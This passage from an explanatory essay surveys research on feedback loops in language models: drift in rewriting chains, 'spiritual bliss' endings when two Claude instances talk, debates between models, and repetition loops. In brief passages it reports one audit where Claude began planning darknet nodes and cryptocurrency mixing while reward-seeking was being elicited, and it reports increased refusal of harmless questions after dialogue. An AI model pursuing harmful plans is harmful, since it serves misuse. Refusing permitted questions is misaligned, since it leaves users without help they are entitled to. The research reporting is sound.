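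Temperature made a large difference. In French chains with a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that chains fall into short cycles when models always choose the most probable token. Once a chain repeats itself, it can't lose anything more. The ordinary prompt already asked the model to keep all the meaning, but a stricter prompt that told it not to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more.

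#### Newer models on longer documents

The models in that study were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used a similar design on 19 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026. The researchers gave each model a real working document, such as an accounting ledger, and a reversible edit to make. The model might split the ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back in order of date. A perfect model would return the original. After ten pairs of edits, the researchers compared the document with the original, using software written for each of 52 professional fields, so that 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms counted as the same.

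The last column below shows what would have remained if every pair of edits had done as much damage as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Projected from the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

All five did better than the projection, so the damage slowed down, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document break first. The slowdown varied a great deal between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, which is why Laban and colleagues argue that short tests can't replace long ones.

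Python code was the only one of the 52 fields that most models handled almost without loss. The errors in the other fields were few but severe, unlike small, steady changes in a tint or a synonym. Laban and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 judge how similar two documents were, and it missed many of the differences that their own software caught. That is a reason for caution about the full marks Gemini gave to GPT-5.5's abstracts.

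### What drops out and what stays

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tracked individual facts through chains of 100 messages written by Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. One starting text was an invented news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 marked details. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most losses occurred in the first 20 steps. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50.

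The name of the city survived in every chain, but percentages, quotations and hedges rarely lasted more than a few steps. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could lose its hedge or disappear by the final version. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found a similar split between gist and detail in medical notes rephrased five times. After each round, the researchers trained separate programs on the notes. Programs that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital did as well as before, but those that assigned the standard codes for each diagnosis got gradually worse, since the codes depend on fine clinical detail.

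Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how sure a text sounds. They wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all averaged close to 4.4. The five more tentative versions started 3.06 points below the five more assertive ones and ended 0.25 below. In Perez and colleagues' terms, the slope is roughly 0.08 and the strength about 0.92.

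Emotion converged less neatly. Five social media posts announced the same new job with increasing excitement, and an AI judge scored them at 2.3, 3.2, 4.0, 5.1 and 6.8 out of 7. After 100 steps they scored 1.1, 1.8, 3.2, 1.5 and 3.7. All five became calmer, but the second most excited post ended flatter than two posts that had started milder. A single attractor can't explain that order, so the particular words in each post, and whether the model treated them as important, must also have mattered.

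### How far the instruction decides the result

Telling a model to pass on the important parts encourages it to delete the rest, so the library story shrank partly because of the instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations in which language models stand in for people, raises the same objection about the whole field. Six language models judged that 50.6% of the simulations' prompts steered the result, although their judgments agreed only moderately with people's.

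The auditors reran another group's telephone game, in which 15 agents were asked to pass on a message in turn "as accurately as possible". They kept that phrase in one set of chains, removed it in another, and in a third asked for the message to be as inaccurate as possible. The message lost its original meaning significantly faster without the phrase, so the models' apparent faithfulness had come at least partly from being asked to be accurate.

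The auditors also report no statistically significant difference between chains without the phrase and chains whose prompts asked for inaccuracy. This doesn't show that a model given a neutral prompt distorts a text as much as one asked to be inaccurate. The estimated difference was 0.044, larger than the 0.011 between keeping and removing the phrase, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant.

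*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises Perez and colleagues because agents that only paraphrase have no memory in which to digest a message as people do. This objection matters more for studying human rumours than for studying the models themselves, where the instruction is part of the loop. An attractor therefore depends on both the model and its instruction. The results so far support this: GPT-4o-mini alternates when told to paraphrase, GPT-5.5 settles when told to improve, and Gemini 3.0 Flash deletes when told to pass on what is important. Small changes in an instruction's wording seem to matter less, since Perez and colleagues obtained similar attractors when they rephrased their three instructions.

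### Typical or exaggerated?

Most of these endpoints look like a return to typical chatbot output, which is usually smooth, moderately confident and low in toxicity. The best candidate for caricature comes from another text that Ghafouri and Ferrara sent through their chains, a balanced account of three views on how organisations should handle personal data. Over 100 steps, Gemini recast the views people held as frameworks with pillars and principles. Words used to tell the reader what to do rose from 1.1% to 3.1% of the text, increasing gradually along the whole chain instead of levelling off early.

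An AI judge scored how far each text had become a framework, from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88. The largest possible standard deviation for that average on this scale is 1.98, so most chains must have ended close to 1 or close to 5. As with Llama 3's positivity, the chains fell into two groups. The framework took over in somewhat more than half of them and hardly appeared in the rest.

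Nobody has published how often Gemini writes a full framework when asked for a short message about data privacy with no earlier text to work from. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether those chains went beyond Gemini's usual output.

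## Why do two copies of a chatbot drift to the same themes?

A rewriting chain repeats its instruction at every step. Two copies of a chatbot can also talk with almost no instruction, so each has little to respond to except the other's messages. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 for the model's system card (May 2025), the test report released with the model, and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

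In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and later wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words and strings of emoji, and some had dwindled to blank space. The language drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic calls this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. We can't tell from the transcripts whether the models feel anything.

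Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95% of them. The emoji averages are less informative. The spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times in all, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation. The other 199 averaged fewer than two, so the most extreme transcripts are a poor guide to the typical one.

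The spiritual phase depended on the instances having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase.

Opus 4 sometimes reached spiritual bliss even when it had a specific task or role. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audits, where the task or role was sometimes harmful. In one audit, the auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Claude began with a plan for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

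Joyful talk of this kind was rare with human users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early testers and a preliminary version of Opus 4 for signs of extreme happiness. It found 1,787 such conversations, and about 4% of them (roughly 70) were enthusiastic philosophical exchanges about consciousness. The screen would have missed calmer discussions, so these figures don't measure how often consciousness came up.

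People had observed drift in self-play before 2025. The card links to earlier posts on X in which users reported the same ending in other Claude models. Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also cites a 2024 experiment in which copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from their assigned personality within eight rounds.

### Later versions of Claude

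Anthropic compared several models in the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model talked to a copy of itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, each beginning with some phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common main topic | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
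| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

The figure for Haiku 4.5's ending comes from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the card, whose author read it off a chart. The other figures come from the card's text.

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90 to 100% reported in 2025. That year, Anthropic counted every conversation that turned to consciousness or to the models' own existence, while in 2026 it gave each conversation a single dominant topic. The notes put Opus 4 at about 35% on the newer chart, so the same model's figure fell by more than half when Anthropic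 changed the method and the prompts.

The newer categories also separate topics that the 2025 count combined. Mythos Preview most often opens by asking how the other instance feels, and its most common topic is uncertainty about its own experience. According to the notes, this was the main topic in about 50% of its conversations, and introspection was the main topic in about 30%. Under the 2025 rule, most of these conversations would probably have counted as being about the models' own existence and experience.

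The evidence that the endings changed is stronger. In the 2026 card, Anthropic describes the bliss ending as long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and reports finding none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

In conversations with each other, copies of Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent but couldn't stop talking. In one conversation, the two instances wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. Each promised to leave the last word to the other, but then one sent a turtle emoji. Anthropic noticed that all the models lacked direction. Some pairs started by inventing a small task, but they abandoned it within a few turns and drifted into goodbyes or repetition.

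Neither the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) nor the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) has a section on self-play.

### What could drive the drift

Astral Codex Ten argues that small biases compound in conversations as they do in copied images. The essay calls Claude "kind of a hippie", with a bias too slight to show in an answer about flatworm genetics. If the essay is right, careful measurement should find the bias in single replies, spiritual talk should increase over the conversation, and models with different biases should end on different themes.

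A small bias toward a theme doesn't necessarily take over a conversation, because each reply depends on the whole transcript. Suppose each message's share of spiritual talk is the average share in the transcript so far, plus 1 percentage point. The 60th message would still be less than 6% spiritual. If each message instead added 1 point to the share in the previous message, the 60th would be 60% spiritual. If each message had 1.1 times the share in the previous message, a conversation starting at 1% would reach 16% by the 30th message and 100% by the 50th. So compounding explains the drift only if the models follow recent messages closely or intensify them.

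The account also fits the spiritual ending better than it fits the interest in consciousness. In the opening messages that Anthropic quotes, Opus 4 already asks what it is like to be an AI or suggests comparing experiences. Interest in consciousness is therefore strong from the start under these prompts, without any amplification by the loop. The gratitude, the Sanskrit and the silence come later, so the loop is more likely to have exaggerated them.

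Another explanation is that the themes come from the character the model is playing. Ko and Geiping summarise an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that a chatbot's "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character. Companies describe it only in part, and the model fills in the rest from its training text. Two free AIs with no human present is a familiar situation in fiction, and a model may simply continue it in the familiar way. In that case the theme should appear early, recur in models from companies that trained on similar text, and change when the prompt gives the speakers a different identity. An easy test would be to ask Opus 4 to write, in a single reply, the end of a long conversation between two AIs with complete freedom. If it wrote about silence and oneness straight away, the loop would be returning to a typical ending that the model had already learned.

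The gratitude may have a simpler cause. Companies train chatbots to be pleasant, so two of them seldom disagree, and without a task they soon have little left to do but return each other's compliments and say goodbye. This explains why the instances stopped at the gratitude stage when they could, and why so many later models ended in single emoji or endless farewells. If so, more argumentative models should avoid such endings. It doesn't explain why Opus 4 turned to Buddhism in particular.

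A model can escalate even with a partner that contributes almost nothing, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also sent the model "hi" over and over. After about seven confused turns, the model usually began a story or a newsletter, which it made more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story followed 11 animals from "Hi-topia" fighting a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". Anthropic's messages contained no praise or ideas, so the model must have been building mainly on its own earlier messages.

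The messages may shrink because they become more predictable. As a transcript grows more uniform, the next message becomes easier to predict, and the model is more likely to repeat the pattern. Repeated paraphrases also became more predictable in this way. If so, a conversation could get stuck repeating itself on any subject, and a higher temperature should delay this. The model's uncertainty about each next token should also fall well before the messages become short. Checking that would require the probabilities the model assigned to every token, not just word counts.

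These explanations can be true together. The character could supply the subject, agreement the thanks, compounding the intensity and predictability the silence.

### Debates that end in different places

If models have biases that compound, each model's conversations should end in their own characteristic way, even on an ordinary subject. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one instance arguing for a statement and the other against it. The debates paired either two copies of the same model or two different models.

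Ko and Geiping converted each message into a vector, as Hintze and colleagues did with captions, and subtracted the average for the topic. The remainder reflected a model's way of arguing more than the topic. In debates between two copies of the same model, these vectors started in the same region and gradually separated by model. The same happened when both speakers were neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

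Ko and Geiping's score for how far apart the end regions lie is less convincing. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both sets, so the score is above 1 for any data, and two identical sets of points would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs and the differences in style are stronger evidence that the endings are specific to particular models.

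When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Results ranged from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68% closer, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart.

The two partners didn't move equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved an average of 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, the least of any model. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 67%, but GPT-4o mini was its only partner in the published list of pairs. Models also moved away from the line between the two usual endpoints, by about four fifths of its length, so a mixed pair didn't just settle on a compromise between two self-play conversations.

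Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do the same. Anthropic had found this habit in Haiku 4.5 with a different prompt and no debate topic, so it seems to come from the model rather than from either experiment's setup.

The models' opinions are the clearest evidence that biases do not always compound. After every turn, each model rated its own view on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models had no assigned sides, they settled at different levels rather than simply becoming more extreme. Grok ended up fairly supportive of the statements, and Claude Haiku ended up below the midpoint. In debates between different models with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen moved towards neutral, and GPT sometimes went from opposing a statement to supporting it, while Grok kept its extreme position.

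A lean that settles at a moderate level behaves like the yellow tint with r below 1. A model's tone could still compound even if its opinions don't, and 20 turns may be too few to detect slow growth. But a lean alone is not enough to predict runaway growth.

### Bliss in other companies' models

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the bliss ending in seven models from six companies. They ran five dialogues per model, each 60 messages long and beginning with "Hello!". The prompt told both speakers that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore whatever called to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each dialogue to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss.

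Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

Dialogues that didn't turn to spiritual bliss could still get stuck. In one, two copies of Grok followed an imaginary lawsuit about a flood through repeated hearings, opening message after message with the same words. In another, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended up offering to help each other lay out a document. So the drift towards repetition is more widespread than the spiritual theme, as the predictability account would suggest.

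The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation. At least part of the difference arises because the two studies define bliss differently. One of Sonnet 4.5's dialogues ended in "profound gratitude and peaceful silence". Lopez-Sola and colleagues count that ending as bliss, but it has none of the capitals, infinity symbols or emoji in Anthropic's description. Their prompt was also more suggestive than Anthropic's "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and their dialogues may have been longer, since each speaker had 30 turns.

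Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that the bliss attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, because different models reach it from different starting points. The three models that mostly didn't reach it are a problem for this view, as are further dialogues with DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five of its dialogues that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss. When the researchers kept the prompt but opened with an arithmetic problem, none of its three dialogues did. It also didn't reach bliss in one dialogue as a tax accountant, or in another as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

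These are small numbers, but they fit the idea that a model fills in a character from the cues it has. They also show that a lean toward spiritual themes doesn't displace every other subject within 60 messages. As with other loops, the opening message can put the same model in a different basin.

### How far the compounding account has been tested

Nobody has directly tested the most important step in Astral Codex Ten's account, in which a barely measurable bias grows into the dominant theme. The account fits the differences between models and the change in endings from one Claude generation to the next, since new training could have changed the bias. But we would also expect both if the model were playing a character filled in from training text. Consciousness comes up early as a topic, which favours the character explanation, and opinions stayed steady in the debates, so compounding isn't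 automatic. Compounding could still plausibly explain the later escalation from warm conversation to bliss.

A direct test would vary only the strength of the lean. Researchers could adjust one model's internal activity so that its first message was 1% spiritual in some dialogues and 2% in others, then measure the spiritual share of every message. If each message's share is a tenth larger than the last one's, doubling the starting lean would bring saturation only about seven messages sooner, at around the 43rd instead of the 50th. If each message adds a fixed amount equal to the lean, doubling it would halve the time. If the model is following a script, doubling the lean should have little effect.

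The same researchers could replace one chatbot's messages with bland replies of similar length. If the other chatbot still drifted to blissful themes, the drift would not require a partner that reflects its enthusiasm.

### What a finished dialogue does to later answers

The transcript of a finished dialogue can act as a very long prompt. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed these transcripts before questionnaires to see whether the models' answers changed. One questionnaire has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe". Without a dialogue, the models as a group rated the world lower on all four scales than a sample of 5,171 people had. After a dialogue, all four averages rose towards the human ones.

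On a second questionnaire, with 42 questions about reality, knowledge and morality, several models shifted in the same direction. They became less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations and more likely to endorse determinism, moral relativism, and the views that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. The freedom prompt alone caused part of the change, but the full dialogue changed more answers. Each model answered this questionnaire after only one dialogue, so the results for individual models are tentative.

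The researchers also gave the models 300 requests for dangerous scientific information. Dialogue increased the share of safe responses a lot for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly for Grok and marginally for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already almost always safe. On 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more often than before dialogue. Grok refused about six times as often, so some of its extra safety may be general caution.

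Dialogues that reached bliss were followed by larger safety gains than the others, but the two groups came mostly from different models. Nearly all the bliss dialogues came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mainly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. DeepSeek also became safer after a dialogue about arithmetic, so spiritual content isn't necessary for the effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore suggest that long, open-ended conversation in a stable style may explain much of it.

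A dialogue can strongly affect a model's later answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions about its worldview when it saw them alone, but declined every one when its own dialogue came first. In one refusal, it wrote that the conversation had just established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature, and that picking a side now would mean returning to "performing certainty".

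## When does a loop settle, cycle, wander or run away?

Two chatbots that say goodbye to each other for fifty turns have settled in one sense, because every message is a farewell. But the transcript keeps growing, and the wording may never repeat. Researchers use "converge" for at least three different outcomes, and each has to be measured differently.

| What has converged | How to check |
|---|---|
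| One chain has stopped changing | Compare its latest output with several earlier ones |
| The spread of outputs has stopped changing | Run many chains and compare the whole collection at widely separated rounds |
| Different starts end in the same place | Start groups of chains from very different inputs, and see whether the groups differ more than repeat runs from one input do |

A loop can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the example of wet and dry days, the weather never stops changing, but the long-run share of dry days doesn't depend on the first day. The coin-flip chains that reuse the last proportion unchanged each end up permanently at all heads or all tails, and the starting proportion affects which.

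### Loops that shrink differences

A loop is a *contraction* if each pass brings any two inputs closer by at least some fixed factor. For example, F(x) = 0.5x + 3 halves the gap between any two inputs, so 0 and 10 become 3 and 8, then 4.5 and 7, then 5.25 and 6.5. Every starting point therefore leads to the same fixed point, 6. There can't be a second fixed point, because a pass would have to halve the gap between the two while leaving both where they were.

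The yellow tint with r below 1 is a contraction with factor r. The factor also limits how far a chain can still move. If the last step had size d and the factor is c, the remaining steps add up to at most c·d/(1 − c). After a step of 0.01, this limit is 0.01 when c is 0.5, but almost 1 when c is 0.99. Tiny steps are therefore weak evidence that a chain is close to where it will settle, unless you also know the factor.

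A loop can run away even if each round brings any two inputs closer together, unless the distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every time. For inputs of 1 or more, F(x) = x + 1/x brings any two closer, but by a smaller proportion as they grow. A chain that starts at 1 reaches 100 after about 5,000 rounds. By then it moves only about 0.01 per round, but it keeps growing without limit.

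Suppose each pass also nudges the tint up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At r = 0.95, individual tints keep moving, but their standard deviation across many chains levels off at about 0.16. At r = 1, nothing pulls a tint back, so even without a per-step bias, the standard deviation across chains reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds and 5 after 10,000. This loop wanders, meaning it can end up far from its start but in no particular direction.

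### What a finite number of texts guarantees

If a loop has no randomness and a finite number of possible outputs, it must eventually produce an output it has already produced. From then on it repeats the same cycle, which is called a fixed point if it contains only one output.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. If a fixed but randomly filled table determined which text followed each one, the loop would typically take around 10²³⁵ rounds to repeat. The rewriting chains that Geng and colleagues ran without randomness repeated within a few steps, far too soon for finiteness to be the explanation. Those models must map many different sentences to the same few wordings.

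Loops with randomness can be studied as *Markov chains*, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain whose state is the text in the window. New tokens lengthen the text until the window is full, and after that the model drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. At a positive temperature, every token has some chance of being chosen, so any full window can turn into any other once the model has replaced all its tokens. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, whatever the prompt was. Once the window is full, the chain never returns to shorter texts.

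Zekri and colleagues tested a toy model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. It reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. When the temperature is lower, a single chain tends to stop changing sooner, but chains from different starts take longer to become alike.

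They also proved a limit on how far a chain can still be from its stationary distribution after n tokens:

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where K is the window length, ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows generated so far, and ε is the smallest chance that one full window turns into another particular one within K steps. Those chances add up to 1 across all possible windows, so ε can't exceed one divided by their number. With 50,000 tokens and a window of only ten, that is about 10⁻⁴⁷, and the formula promises almost nothing until the model has written something like 10⁴⁷ tokens. Real models may converge much faster, but the theorem can't show that they do so within any experiment.

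Nucleus sampling also violates the theorem's main condition, because it gives unlikely tokens zero probability. There could then be several separate regions that a chain can't leave once it enters.

### Basins that only look permanent

The same reasoning covers a rewriting loop with a maximum text length, so in theory the starting point eventually stops affecting almost every sampled loop. In practice, it matters how long that takes. Suppose a picture-and-caption loop moves between lighthouses and cathedrals. In each round, a lighthouse has a 0.1% chance of becoming a cathedral, and a cathedral has a 0.2% chance of becoming a lighthouse. In the long run, two thirds of the pictures show lighthouses.

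| Rounds | Lighthouses, if the chain began with a lighthouse | Lighthouses, if it began with a cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 9% |
| 100 | 91% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 63% |

An experimenter who stopped after 50 rounds would report two attractors, each holding more than 90% of its chains, but after 1,000 rounds the starting picture hardly matters. The gap between the two columns is multiplied by 0.997 each round, which is the sum of the two chances of staying put, minus 1. The motif changes that Hintze and colleagues saw in their 1,000-round runs would fit this pattern.

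*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applied this arithmetic to conversations. The researchers asked three open models long series of questions and recorded whether each reply showed some behaviour, such as refusing to answer. On one set of risky requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time on average, and an answer followed an answer 67% of the time. The factor is 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57, so only about 6% of the effect of one refusal remains five questions later, a faster decay than in the lighthouse example.

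Some of the persistence may come from the order of the questions rather than from memory. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and two similar requests might both be refused even in separate conversations. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions, but we would expect that under either explanation.

### Five feedback loops compared

Vats and colleagues looked for a common rule behind five kinds of loop. Two of them involve no randomness:

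- Following Lucier, they filtered a reading of *War and Peace* through the measured acoustics of ten spaces, 50 times for each, and reset the volume after every pass.
- They ran the CycleGAN loop between horses and zebras for 200 rounds.

The other three use diffusion models, whose starting noise makes every pass random:

- A frozen model drew each new picture from features of the previous one, for 250 rounds with handwritten digits and 50 with photographs.
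- In each generation, a new model learned from the previous model's pictures and from labels saying what they showed. This ran for 100 generations with digits and 10 with photographs.
- The same retraining ran without labels for 100 generations, with digits only.

The photographs came in five categories: cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds. In the retraining loops, no original pictures entered the training data after the start.

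For the diffusion loops, Vats and colleagues measured the distance between whole collections of pictures by comparing the average and spread of the features that an image classifier detects in them. *Local drift* is the distance from the previous generation, and *cumulative drift* is the distance from the originals. In the frozen digit loop, local drift levelled off after about 20 rounds, but the loop had not yet settled, because cumulative drift kept rising until around round 200.

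In the labelled digit loop, both measures were flat by about generation 90. Without labels, cumulative drift rose almost linearly for all 100 generations, and the digit 4 disappeared around generation 87.

In the labelled loop, the digits became repetitive but stayed legible. The photographs lost most of their content within five generations and were close to noise by the tenth. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to compressibility, since a handwritten digit can be described with a few numbers and a photograph of a monkey needs many more. But the digit models also trained on more pictures. Each trained on 51 million, counting repeats (200,000 batches of 256), while each photograph model trained on 12 million (300,000 batches of 40). The photograph models may have collapsed sooner partly because they were less well trained from the start.

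#### Does "when and only when" hold up?

Vats and colleagues use the term *neural resonance* for a loop that ends in a small, stable set of features, much as Lucier's recording ends in a few tones. They conclude that it occurs "when (and only when)" two conditions hold. The loop must be *ergodic*, meaning that it forgets its start and approaches a single stationary distribution. It must also show *directional contraction*, meaning that the variation among its outputs shrinks to fewer independent directions. They count the directions with

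(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

Three directions with equal variance give 3, and variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. Requiring this number to fall is weaker than requiring contraction in the mathematical sense. In the frozen digit loop, for example, the number of directions fell while pictures of the same digit moved further apart.

| Ergodic | Fewer directions | Loop | Result |
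|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Frozen model and labelled retraining, digits and photographs | Both drifts level off |
| Yes | Yes | Retraining without labels | Still drifting after 100 generations |
| No | Yes | Filtered speech | Approaches an end state set by the room |
| No | No | CycleGAN | Endings depend on the starting picture |
| Yes | No | None tested | |

The "when" half is close to true by definition. If a loop approaches one stationary distribution and its variation has shrunk permanently, it will end in a small, stable set of features. The run without labels doesn't contradict this, since it may level off later. But the proof that the diffusion loops are ergodic depends on random noise giving every picture some chance of following any other. Like the theorem about language models, it therefore gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

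The evidence that resonance requires both ergodicity and directional contraction is much weaker. CycleGAN lacks both, so it can't show that either one is necessary. Vats and colleagues rule out the speech loop because it has no randomness, but a loop can converge to the same result from any start without randomness, as repeatedly applying 0.5x + 3 does. Repeated filtering also makes a room's strongest frequency dominate any recording that contains it, which looks like resonance even though it doesn't meet the definition. The need for directional contraction remains untested because the evidence includes no ergodic loop whose variation failed to shrink.

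CycleGAN's loop is hard to classify. Vats and colleagues describe its pictures as settling into particular textures and stripes, but also as switching among several modes. Their measures of variation fluctuated throughout the 200 rounds and rose overall. They couldn't measure its drift reliably, because the pictures soon stopped resembling anything the classifier could recognize. The loop has no randomness, so it must repeat eventually, but it never settled on one state in 200 rounds.

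### One model, two instructions

The instruction alone can change what a loop does. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two loops on a small DeepSeek model, both starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one, the model made the sentence slightly more natural each time while keeping its meaning. In the other, it summarised the sentence and then negated the main idea "in an abstract way". Both loops ran for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8.

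Tacheny scored how similar sentences were in meaning, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments, where 1 means identical. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negating loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negating loop exploratory, and concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls the behaviour. The experiment supports an effect of the instruction, but it can't rule out an effect of the model because it tested only one.

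A single starting sentence also can't show contraction in the mathematical sense, which means that the gap between two inputs shrinks. A sentence about tax law would presumably still be about tax law after 50 rounds, since the instruction was to preserve the meaning. The rewriting loop may keep each chain near its start without bringing different chains together.

The full list of rewrites also shows changes that the similarity score didn't capture. From round 3 to round 13, the sentence alternated without exception between bridging cultural divides and transcending cultural boundaries, much like the two-step cycles in other paraphrasing experiments. Tacheny reports no cycling, but counts a loop as cycling only if it alternates between separate clusters of meaning, and these two wordings mean nearly the same thing.

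Meanwhile the sentence grew from 11 words to 15 after ten rounds, 20 after twenty and 27 after fifty. The original "generations" turned into "time and geography" and finally into "time zones". By the end of the experiment, the chain had roughly settled in meaning and had cycled for a while in wording, but the sentence was still getting longer.

### Repetition that feeds itself

Repetition can run away even within a single answer, because a model's earlier words are part of its input. In an older example, a model describing the Moon wrote over and over that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pasted the same sentence into a model's input up to 100 times and measured the probability of each token in the sentence. A single earlier copy made more than 90% of the tokens more likely. The probabilities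 then rose with almost every further copy until they leveled off.

Ordinary sentences rose in probability faster than strings of random words. A model that always picks the most likely token is therefore especially prone to getting stuck, because its own sentences start out with high probability. *Penalty Decoding*, a 2023 analysis, likewise found strong self-reinforcement when the model always picked the most likely token and much less under random sampling.

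The problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if one long phrase appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that supplied its training examples looped in 4%.

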